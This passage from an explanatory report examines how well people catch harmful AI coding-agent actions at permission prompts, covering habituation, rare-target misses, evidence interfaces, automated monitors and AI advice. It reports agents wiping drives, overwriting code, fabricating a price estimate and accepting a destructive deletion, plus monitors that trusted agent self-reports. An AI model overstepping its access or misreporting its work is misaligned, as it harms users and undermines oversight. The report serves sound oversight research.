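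The rate fell 21 percentage points further in the group whose warnings always looked the same, which is good evidence of habituation. Students may also have lost interest in the study, or learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But those reasons applied equally to both groups, so they don't explain the difference. Rarity and ignorance don't explain the decline either, because risky warnings were common throughout and the students knew the rules. The 11-point fall in the other group could have several causes.

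In the statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7% when the warning's design stayed the same and 1.2% when it changed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of rejection at the next warning, though this estimate is much less certain. In a companion experiment, Vance and colleagues tracked eye movements and brain activity over a five-day week and also found that attention recovered only partly between days.

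The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, or about 70 in three weeks. A busy user of a coding agent could answer that many permission prompts in a day. That user's attention may decline at a different rate per prompt, because the students were choosing apps and had no other task to return to. An earlier experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues summarise, repeated a dialog in much quicker succession. Only 14% of users immediately recognised that its contents had changed. Anthropic's testers had a similar task and almost the same result, but the methods were so different that the match is probably a coincidence.

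### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When 50% of the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

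A permission prompt usually requires a judgement about one item, so classification experiments are a closer comparison than search experiments. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one in which 57 students decided whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. After practice and two blocks in which half the cells were cancerous, one group classified 12 blocks of 80 pictures in which only 10% of the cells were cancerous. On average, these students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Another group, which saw 90% cancerous cells, raised many false alarms instead. Both groups classified the same number of pictures, so repetition alone can't explain why their errors went in opposite directions.

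Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues used the majority vote of seven students, the group missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a single student did, because each student was more likely to miss one than to catch it. Similarly, if three people reviewing permission prompts each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, a majority vote would catch about 5%. Letting any one of them block a command would raise the rate to about 35%, but would also multiply the number of safe commands blocked by mistake.

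*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. In the theory the paper uses, people have one threshold for deciding that an item is a target and another for giving up the search. If the same is true of permission prompts, a user who expects no danger might both require stronger signs of harm and stop reading sooner.

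Some of this shift is reasonable, since the earlier rule for $\beta^*$ requires more evidence when harmful requests are rarer. The shift is a mistake when the harm is serious enough to outweigh its rarity, as with a command that would publish a company's passwords.

The criterion shifted more in experiments that told people after each answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues therefore think that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for work with little feedback. They also found signs that small studies with large effects were overrepresented in the literature. Users of agents get incomplete feedback. After most approvals the command runs and nothing goes wrong, while the harm from a bad approval may appear much later or go unnoticed. Users could therefore learn that danger is rare without learning what they missed. The students who classified blood cells received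 no feedback during the main task, but the researchers told them before each block how common cancerous cells were, which may explain why they still missed so many.

Experience offers limited protection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. Harmful commands may also be much rarer than the targets in most experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game about searching luggage spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so the difference may not be entirely due to players not expecting them. A programmer who has never seen a command that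 steals passwords would also lack practice at recognising one.

### What the agent data can and can't separate

Habituation and rarity both predict that a user will miss more harmful actions in a long session, because every safe prompt repeats the same design and adds evidence that harmful prompts are rare. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers who had answered 50 prompts had seen more repetition and more evidence of rarity, so we can't tell which caused the fall from 17% to 5%. The higher catch rate in the browser game fits an effect of rarity, since a third of the commands were threats, but the players also had shorter sessions and were explicitly told to look for danger.

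The two causes may not be fully separate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task or about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering explained much of the effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rare targets probably make people's attention drift, and that rarity also has some direct effect.

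This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding that rarity changes only the criterion, because distraction should make people worse at telling targets from other items. The experiment is small and relies on self-reports, so it doesn't overturn the larger body of research. But it suggests that a long run of safe prompts may both bore users and make them expect less danger.

An experiment with agents could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of harmful prompts being rare by varying the two independently. Participants would answer either 5 or 50 prompts before a harmful test prompt, and within each group, some would see several harmful prompts along the way and others none. If the catch rate fell after 50 prompts even among people who had regularly seen harmful ones, rarity could not explain the drop. If it fell only among people who had seen no harmful ones, habituation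 to the prompt's design would be an unlikely cause.

The answer would affect what designers should change. Varying a prompt's appearance can counter habituation, though the app experiment suggests that this would only slow the decline. To counter the rarity of harmful actions, a tool could occasionally show a harmful test prompt and then tell the user whether they had caught it. Epping and colleagues tried something similar with people who label medical images online. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled, and people missed fewer of them when cancerous cells made up half of the images that came with feedback. Such tests would give a coding agent's users more prompts to review, which would take time and add to the repetition.

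## Whether better evidence in the prompt helps

Coding agents usually show a command and leave the user to work out its effects, so even a user who reads every permission prompt can approve a harmful action.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them an agent had done actual harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. The rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. (The two counts add up to more than 105 because some reports involve both problems.)

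In one example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the old and new words. The user had to decipher the whole script to learn that one word in one file would change. A short command that runs a script, such as `python3 setup.py`, can be just as hard to understand.

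These counts can't measure how often uninformative prompts lead to harm, because people rarely publicly report a prompt they answered correctly. Better prompts may also have a limited effect, because most of the 105 reports involve users who had turned prompts off. Those users would benefit only if better prompts persuaded them to turn prompts back on. That could happen, since Zhong and colleagues think uninformative prompts are part of why people allow everything.

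Some tools now offer explanations of commands as well as showing them. In Claude Code, users can press Ctrl+E on supported prompts to see an explanation of the command and its risk (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). This adds no reading when the command is familiar, but a user who approves by reflex will never press the key. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, has an experimental feature that automatically adds an AI-generated risk level and a short explanation to requests to run commands (GitHub, 2026). A risk level is close to a recommendation. Explanations can also be wrong, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells users to review the details of a tool call as well as the agent's account of it.

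### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of giving people more evidence but no advice. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were harmful and six were legitimate.

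The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A more detailed version added the exact tool call, including the file and the recipient. The chronological log also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done so far.

The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. It quoted the user's instructions at the top and showed the file's history next to the pending action. A consequence statement just above the buttons described the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. In the invoice example, the user would read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user could open the log entries behind the statement. The statement did not indicate whether the action broke the rules, so the user still had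 to compare the action with the instruction to send only summary totals.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time | NASA-TLX (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

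People made better decisions with more evidence, but they also worked harder. Compared with the conventional prompt, the log reduced the unsafe approval rate by 22.5 percentage points, more than doubled the decision time and raised the NASA-TLX workload score by 17 points. Participants who used the conventional prompt scored only 57% on comprehension, compared with 77% for the log, and approved more than half of the harmful requests. They had little to read, and often too little to find the problem, so the prompt's low workload score doesn't mean that the decision was easy.

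Some of the improvement came from greater caution, because participants with more evidence also blocked more legitimate requests. The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give a rough idea of how much. From the conventional prompt to the ledger, $d'$ rises from about 1.3 to 1.8, while $c$ falls from about 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose the people who used the ledger had blocked only 8.3% of legitimate requests, as the conventional group did. Their catch rate $H$ would then follow from

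$$z(H) = d' + z(F) = 1.77 - 1.38 = 0.39$$

which gives about 65%. The actual catch rates were 76% with the ledger and 45% with the conventional prompt. So about two-thirds of the gain came from telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, and the rest from saying no more often.

### Arranging the evidence

The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of arrangement alone. The ledger saved about 5 seconds per decision but lowered the NASA-TLX score by only 1.3 points. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the consequence statement reduces the work of reconstructing what happened, but people still have to read the evidence. The questionnaire may also have missed a small benefit, because participants rated the whole session at the end and had no second interface to compare it with.

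The effect on decisions is uncertain. Participants approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 lower to 3.8 higher. The ledger probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one. They estimate that it lowered the approval rate for legitimate requests by 1.7 points, with an interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher. The intervals are wide mainly because only 20 people used each interface. They didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The evidence that people benefit from having the information at all is stronger, since the gap between the conventional prompt and the log is almost three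 times as large as the gap between the log and the ledger.

The ledger seemed to help most where a log is tedious to search. In tasks with 12 steps, participants approved 13 of 60 harmful requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files before reaching the one the agent wants to send. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation for such cases. These groups of requests are too small to show reliably where the ledger fails.

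### The price of evidence when harm is rare

Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, so participants had good reason to read each one closely. For someone who uses an agent every day, perhaps 1% of requests or fewer might be harmful. The research on rare targets suggests that this user would miss a larger share of them, even with the same evidence on the screen. The user could also stop reading the consequence statement after it has described 99 harmless outcomes in a row.

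Rarity also makes each additional catch more expensive. The ledger took 16.9 seconds longer per request than the conventional prompt and raised the catch rate by 30.8 percentage points. If $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, the extra reading time for each additional harmful action caught is

$$\frac{16.9 \text{ seconds}}{0.308 \times p}$$

The review time for each additional harmful action caught is just under 2 minutes when half of the requests are harmful, about 90 minutes when one in 100 is, and 15 hours when one in 1,000 is. These estimates treat the medians as averages and assume that people stay as careful as they were in the experiment, so the real times would probably be longer. When one request in 100 is harmful, users would also block about 19 more legitimate actions for each additional harmful one they caught.

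A user could reasonably spend ninety minutes saving a company's only copy of its customer records, but not preventing a deletion that takes a minute to reverse. Detailed evidence on every prompt would therefore waste much of the user's time, particularly with agents that ask often. Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial agents they examined relied at least partly on frequent approval prompts.

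### When the consequence statement is wrong

Participants in the experiment saw only correct consequence statements. In real use, software has to write these statements, and it can miss things. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which files went into which others, without relying on the agent's own account. They tested it on 120 harmful and 120 legitimate actions. The monitor recognised 107 of the harmful ones, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. It did worse when the harm depended on earlier steps, recognising 86% of those cases with a complete record of events and 64% with a partial one.

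If the monitor misses a connection, the user may read a confidently worded statement that leaves out the reason to refuse. This could be worse than a raw log, because the user has less reason to look further. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every claim to link to its evidence and every gap to be clearly marked. They also call for an experiment with deliberately wrong statements to see whether people catch them. The links protect only users who open them, and users are more likely to do so if checking is quick. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a 303-participant study of how easily agents can be used to deceive people, likewise concludes that verification should take the user little effort.

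The monitor also did much worse when Hossain and colleagues removed its comparison of actions with the user's instructions. It detected 30 of 80 harmful actions that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and raised false alarms on 15 of 120 legitimate actions, up from 5. A label that rates a command's risk without reference to the user's request could likewise miss overreach such as the transfer in the invoice example.

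### Why a reasonable process misleads

Users can also judge an agent by its trace, the record of its plan, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They mostly judged whether the agent's finished work was correct, which is a different task from approving an action in advance. But a user has to read the same kind of record to check where the details of a proposed action came from, such as a list of fourteen branch names.

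The researchers first watched people use the existing interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. People found the traces long and repetitive, and some chose not to follow up their doubts. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

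Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary explained the answer and linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, along with the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own set of only three tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

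Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a step can fail even when the overall process is reasonable. A sensible way to answer the aquarium question is to look up the prices, multiply the cost of the day tickets by four and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of these steps could look the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. Similarly, "list the branches, select the old ones, delete them" is a good plan for cleaning up branches, but it can delete a colleague's recent work if the list is out of date.

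A summary of the agent's process can reveal a missing step, but it is much less useful for finding a step that the agent carried out badly. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a review's author had a child.

The specification directs the user's attention to the result. For the branch deletion, it might list the requirement that nobody has worked on any of the branches in the past three months, and the assumption that "old branches" includes those on the shared server. The user can check the requirement against the dates, and reject the assumption if they meant only the branches on their own laptop, without judging whether the agent's overall approach was sensible. Participants particularly liked the assumptions, which revealed choices they would otherwise have missed. In the aquarium task, for example, only two people had noticed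 the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State.

Participants took longer with the specification, averaging 525 seconds per task compared with about 390 with either of the other summaries. They also went back to the full trace more often, and some found the list hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done. The times include thinking aloud and writing answers, so they don't measure how long a permission decision would take.

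### Finding errors faster without finding more

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement was marked as met, contradicted or unknown, and clicking on it showed the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | With specification |
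|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The number of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the published averages. Participants found errors faster with the specification, but they didn't find more of them. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting correct answers that people using the ordinary trace had rejected. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the specification. These estimates are imprecise because the study had so few participants. The interval for the time saved on errors includes zero, and the one for the increase in confidence only just excludes it.

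The marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it hadn't. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Checking that a total is four times the ticket price can make the answer feel verified, even if the ticket price is wrong. People would probably check less outside the study. Participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, but several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use.

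Confidence matters because a user with doubts may ask a colleague or make a backup before continuing. A summary that removes those doubts without changing how many errors users catch could therefore increase the harm from the errors they miss.

Confidence matched accuracy better among people who used the ledger than among those who used the log, with Brier scores of 0.143 and 0.164. The Brier score is the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. It also improves when people make fewer mistakes, so it doesn't measure overconfidence alone. The result was more encouraging than the trace study's, possibly because the ledger correctly described a consequence and left the verdict to the user. The specification in the trace study gave a verdict on each requirement, and some of those verdicts were wrong.

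### Showing effects after the command runs

Sometimes nobody can list a command's effects in advance. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that turns source code into a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the same command can secretly read the user's private keys and change their settings. A better description of `cargo build` would not reveal these effects.

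Their alternative, YoloFS, lets the command run but keeps its file changes separate until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of the files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens a file in a sensitive place, and the prompt names the file. Deciding whether the agent may read a particular private key is much easier than deciding whether to approve a build command that might read it.

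Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command had hidden destructive effects. The original files survived in all 11. In 8 tasks, the agent saw the list of changes, recognised the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, it accepted the damage as normal. In one of these, a deployment script had deleted the source code folder, and the agent considered the deletion part of deployment. The user would have had to spot it in the final review.

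No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show how many would have spotted it. Reviewing one list at the end interrupts less than answering prompts throughout, but a user may skim fifty changed files just as they would skim fifty prompts. The method also protects only files on the user's own machine. It can't hold back an email or a deletion on a shared server, so the user still needs the evidence before approving those actions.

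## What happens when an AI recommends and the user decides

An AI can recommend an answer as well as supply evidence. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures both cognitive load and decisions when people see such a recommendation at an agent's permission prompt. The findings come from studies of other tasks, such as word puzzles, image labelling, fact-checking and phone permissions.

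Several studies of agents come close to testing whether an AI's recommendations reduce the mental cost of permission decisions. Hossain and colleagues measured mental load and decisions, but none of their four interfaces gave advice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model allowed some actions and passed the others to the user without a recommendation. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, let 16 people choose how broad a permission should be, for example whether an agent could search one folder or everything. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that predicted with 85% accuracy whether a person would let an agent share a piece of data, but they didn't show users the predictions as advice. Many of their 205 participants granted too much or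 too little access, so a model that imitates users could repeat their mistakes.

The tasks in other experiments differ from permission prompts in ways that probably matter. Participants usually have no other work to return to, the AI's advice is often wrong, and mistakes are all about equally serious. A user at a permission prompt is often in the middle of something else and sees mostly harmless requests, and one wrong answer can do more damage than a hundred others.

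### The catch rate with advice

Some of the effect on harmful actions follows from arithmetic. Let $r$ be the AI's recall, the share of harmful actions for which it recommends "deny". Let $h$ be the share of those recommendations that the user heeds, and $m$ the user's catch rate for the harmful actions for which the AI recommends "allow". The catch rate with advice is then

$$rh + (1-r)m$$

The table applies this to two imaginary users. The recall of 0.89 is the catch rate of the automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment. Without advice, the inattentive user catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, and the careful user catches 80%, like Reviewer B in the first example. The values of $h$ and $m$ are assumptions.

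| User | Catch rate without advice | $h$ | $m$ | Catch rate with advice | Recall below which advice does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 13.6% | 0.80 | 0.02 | 71% | 15% |
| Careful | 80% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 88% | 77% |

The inattentive user gains a lot, because following good advice most of the time is much better than approving nearly everything. The careful user gains 8 percentage points, and only because this AI gives good advice.

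Deference lowers $m$, because a user who would have noticed a problem alone approves the action when the AI recommends "allow". To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare people with and without advice on the same harmful actions, since the ones an AI misses may be harder for everyone. Anthropic's testers, who had no advice, caught 5% of the commands that the automated reviewer allowed. If advice reduced that to 2%, their overall catch rate would fall by only a third of a percentage point. If a careful user's $m$ fell from 0.60 to 0.30, the overall rate would fall by 3.3 points, and by more if the AI's recall were worse.

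With $u$ for the catch rate without advice, advice lowers the user's catch rate when recall is below

$$r^* = \frac{u-m}{h-m}$$

For the careful user, this threshold is $(0.80-0.30)/(0.95-0.30)$, or 77%. It would be 57% if $m$ were 0.60, and 84% if the user approved everything the AI recommended allowing. An AI can easily be above the threshold for some actions and below it for others. With only a partial record of events, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built recognised 64% of harmful actions that depended on earlier steps. If recommendations had the same recall, the careful user would catch 72% of such actions, compared with 80% when reviewing alone.

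Both users in the table catch less than the 89% that the AI would block by itself, though the careful user comes within about one percentage point. The careful user loses 4.5 points by overriding correct "deny" recommendations and gains back 3.3 by catching some of what the AI missed. But the user can also approve legitimate actions that the AI recommends denying, a benefit that the catch rate doesn't measure.

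Wrong "deny" recommendations could also reduce $h$ over time. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is harmful, and the AI recommends denying 89% of the harmful ones and 5% of the legitimate ones. In 10,000 requests, the user would see 584 "deny" recommendations, of which 89 would be right. If the user learned from this to heed only half of the correct ones, and was otherwise like the inattentive user in the table, they would catch about 45% of harmful actions.

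### Faster answers, same accuracy

Benk and Miller compared different kinds of help in an online experiment with 290 people in Britain. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a certain theme was present. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The first group had no help. The second saw a yes-or-no recommendation, prepared in advance with the language model GPT-4 and right 70% of the time. The third also saw an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and the fourth could explore alternative interpretations alongside the recommendation. The fifth could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

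People who got only a recommendation were fastest, at 28.9 seconds on average, and people who explored without one were slowest, at 48.5 seconds. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, the ability to tell a real theme from a false one.

The recommendations did lower the criterion, so people who saw one needed less evidence than people with no help before saying that a theme was present. The criterion $c$ was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with exploration added. For exploration without a recommendation, the difference was only 0.09, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about the subject were better at the puzzles, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

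A shift of 0.34 is large enough to matter at a permission prompt. Reviewer A from the first example catches 20% of harmful actions and blocks 1% of legitimate ones. With the same sensitivity, A would catch 31% and block about 2.5% if the criterion were 0.34 lower, and would catch only 12% if it were 0.34 higher. The puzzle results don't show which way advice would shift the criterion at a permission prompt, because saying that a theme is present could correspond to either spotting a threat or accepting what the agent proposes.

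The lack of any gain in accuracy may not carry over either. People can't improve much by following an adviser that is wrong 30% of the time. Anthropic's testers would have done far better by copying the automated reviewer than by relying on their own judgment.

### Whether advice reduces the load

The time saved doesn't show that the puzzles took less mental effort. Benk and Miller asked participants about cognitive load afterwards but report no result. A recommendation can add to the load, because the user has to decide whether to trust it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes this as a burden that accumulates with every piece of advice, and cites research on medical software in which frequent recommendations made clinicians less willing to accept them.

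Few studies directly measure how AI recommendations affect the mental effort of deciding. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports no significant differences in NASA-TLX workload scores among people who made moral decisions with recommendations from different sources. The experiment included a group without recommendations, but the published statistics fit a comparison of three groups rather than four, so this result may not include people who decided alone. Moral dilemmas also involve little information to look up, so advice can't save much work.

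Users' expectations about workload are a poor substitute for measuring it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that AI would make simple tasks less demanding on all five NASA-TLX items the study used. On three of those items, the tasks were more demanding than they had predicted.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens to mental load when people rely less on an AI's advice. The 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. Those given an ordinary payment for correct answers accepted about half of the AI's answers without trying the image themselves. Another group could earn a bonus for classifying images correctly themselves, but only on images where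 the AI was unsure.

The targeted bonus reduced acceptance from 51% to 20% and raised NASA-TLX workload scores. Participants also classified an average of 23.6 images instead of 25.4. Accuracy rose by only one percentage point overall, but by more than seven on the images that people tend to classify better than the AI. This suggests that accepting advice spares people the effort of judging for themselves, and that this effort helps most where the AI is weak. Part of the extra workload may have come from keeping track of the bonuses.

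### Advice about phone permissions

Researchers tried permission advice on phones long before AI agents. In *Follow My Recommendations*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) built an assistant that recommended which apps should have access to data such as the user's location or contacts. They tested it with 72 people on their own Android phones. According to a university news article, *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), 49 of them used the assistant and 23 did not. Spice also reports that without it, a typical user would have to decide well over a hundred such settings.

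Users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. Over the following days, they received daily notifications encouraging them to review their settings, and they changed only 5.1% of those they had adopted. The notifications make it less likely that people had forgotten about the settings, but a low reversal rate can mean either that the advice suited them or that they never examined it closely. Preferences often have no right answer to check against, whereas a command that uploads a company's passwords is harmful whatever the user prefers. The assistant also recommended lasting settings, which people could consider at leisure, whereas an agent's user has to answer one request after another.

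A more recent experiment on phone permissions asked people to decide before they saw the advice. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025), 307 people in Britain and the United States described their attitude to privacy in their own words and then decided on 52 imagined permission requests from well-known apps. A language model read each person's description and decided on the same requests. The participants then saw up to eight of the model's decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed.

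In 611 cases, the person and the model disagreed about whether to allow access. After reading the model's reasons, people sided with it 49% of the time, kept their own view 42% of the time, and were unsure in the rest. They were much more willing to become stricter than more lenient. They sided with the model in 60% of cases where they had permanently allowed access and the model had refused it, compared with 27% where they had refused access and the model had allowed it.

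Some of this was probably an improvement. Groschupp and colleagues defined the right answer for 12 of the requests, such as refusing access unrelated to the app's purpose. Where the person and the model disagreed on these, the model was right 86% of the time. But the researchers point out that they can't distinguish correct reasons from merely persuasive ones. Agreeing in the survey also had no effect on the participants' phones.

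The figures still give a rough idea of $h$ and $m$ for users who decide first. A user who catches 80% of harmful actions but changes their mind after 27% of wrong "allow" recommendations would have an $m$ of $0.80 \times 0.73$, or 0.58, almost twice the value in the table. An inattentive user who reversed 60% of their wrong approvals after a correct "deny" recommendation would have an $h$ of about 0.65, and would catch just under 60% of harmful actions with an AI that has 89% recall. Neither user would save effort, because both must make the whole decision before seeing the advice.

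### People with AI compared with AI alone

Broader research on human-AI decisions fits the pattern in the arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better ($g = -0.23$, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

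The result depended on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better than people, adding a person made the outcome worse than the AI's alone ($g = -0.54$). When people were better, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
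| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI. People who barely beat chance at spotting fake hotel reviews have little basis for deciding which advice to reject. A programmer who understands Git might resemble the bird classifiers when reviewing the branch deletion, but Anthropic's testers were clearly closer to the people who judged the hotel reviews.

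The newer experiments made it less certain that people with AI do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But an October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone), found the same pattern as the original. It used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 results that included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two ($g = -0.35$).

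The analyses disagree about whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that provided them. The 2026 comparison is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. That analysis also relied on work by AI agents, which was checked only on a small scale.

Both analyses combine very different tasks and measures, and neither gives extra weight to the most damaging mistakes. They are good evidence that advice usually helps people and that people often fail to take full advantage of it, but much weaker evidence about whether a person would catch the one deletion that the AI got wrong.

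### Deferring to save effort

People who follow advice without checking it are not necessarily being careless. Holstein and colleagues set out when it pays to do so. Let $P_{AI}$ be the probability that the advice is right and $P_H$ the probability that the user would be right after working out the answer alone. Let $\lambda$ be the cost of that effort, and $\gamma + \beta$ the reward for a right decision plus the penalty for a wrong one. A rational user accepts the advice when

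$$P_{AI} \geq P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\beta}$$

Suppose checking a command takes 30 seconds and a wrong decision wastes 10 minutes. The user should then accept an AI's advice without checking the command, even if the AI is up to 5 percentage points less accurate than they are. They would make more mistakes but lose less time overall. If a wrong decision wastes 10 hours, the acceptable accuracy gap shrinks to less than a tenth of a point.

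The case for deferring to an "allow" recommendation is stronger still when harm is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the AI recommends allowing 9,416, and 11 of these are harmful, or one in 856. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models when it is worth checking an AI's work at all. The model treats checking as a search in which the time to find an existing error varies around an average $\kappa$. If $q$ is the probability of an error, $c$ the cost of missing it and $R$ the cost of fixing it when found, checking pays only when

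$$q > \frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

Suppose a user needs 30 seconds on average to find what is wrong with a command, and loses nothing by denying it. Without advice, when one request in 100 is harmful, checking is worthwhile if a harmful action would waste more than 50 minutes of the user's time. After an "allow" recommendation, checking is worthwhile only if the action would waste more than about 7 hours. A user who starts skimming requests that the AI recommends allowing may therefore be responding sensibly to better information.

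The model also implies that users who choose the best amount of checking respond to a better AI by checking less. As long as checking is still worth the effort, they let errors through at the same rate however good the AI is. Better recommendations would then save users time without reducing the number of harmful actions they approve. Further improvements reduce errors only once the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the effort. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how people find errors, and nobody has tested it on people who answer permission prompts.

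Interviews with users support part of this account. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking an AI's work less when little was at stake, they were short of time or they trusted the AI. Some did so deliberately, while others had slipped into it without noticing. One participant became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

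### When the advice is wrong on a rare, costly request

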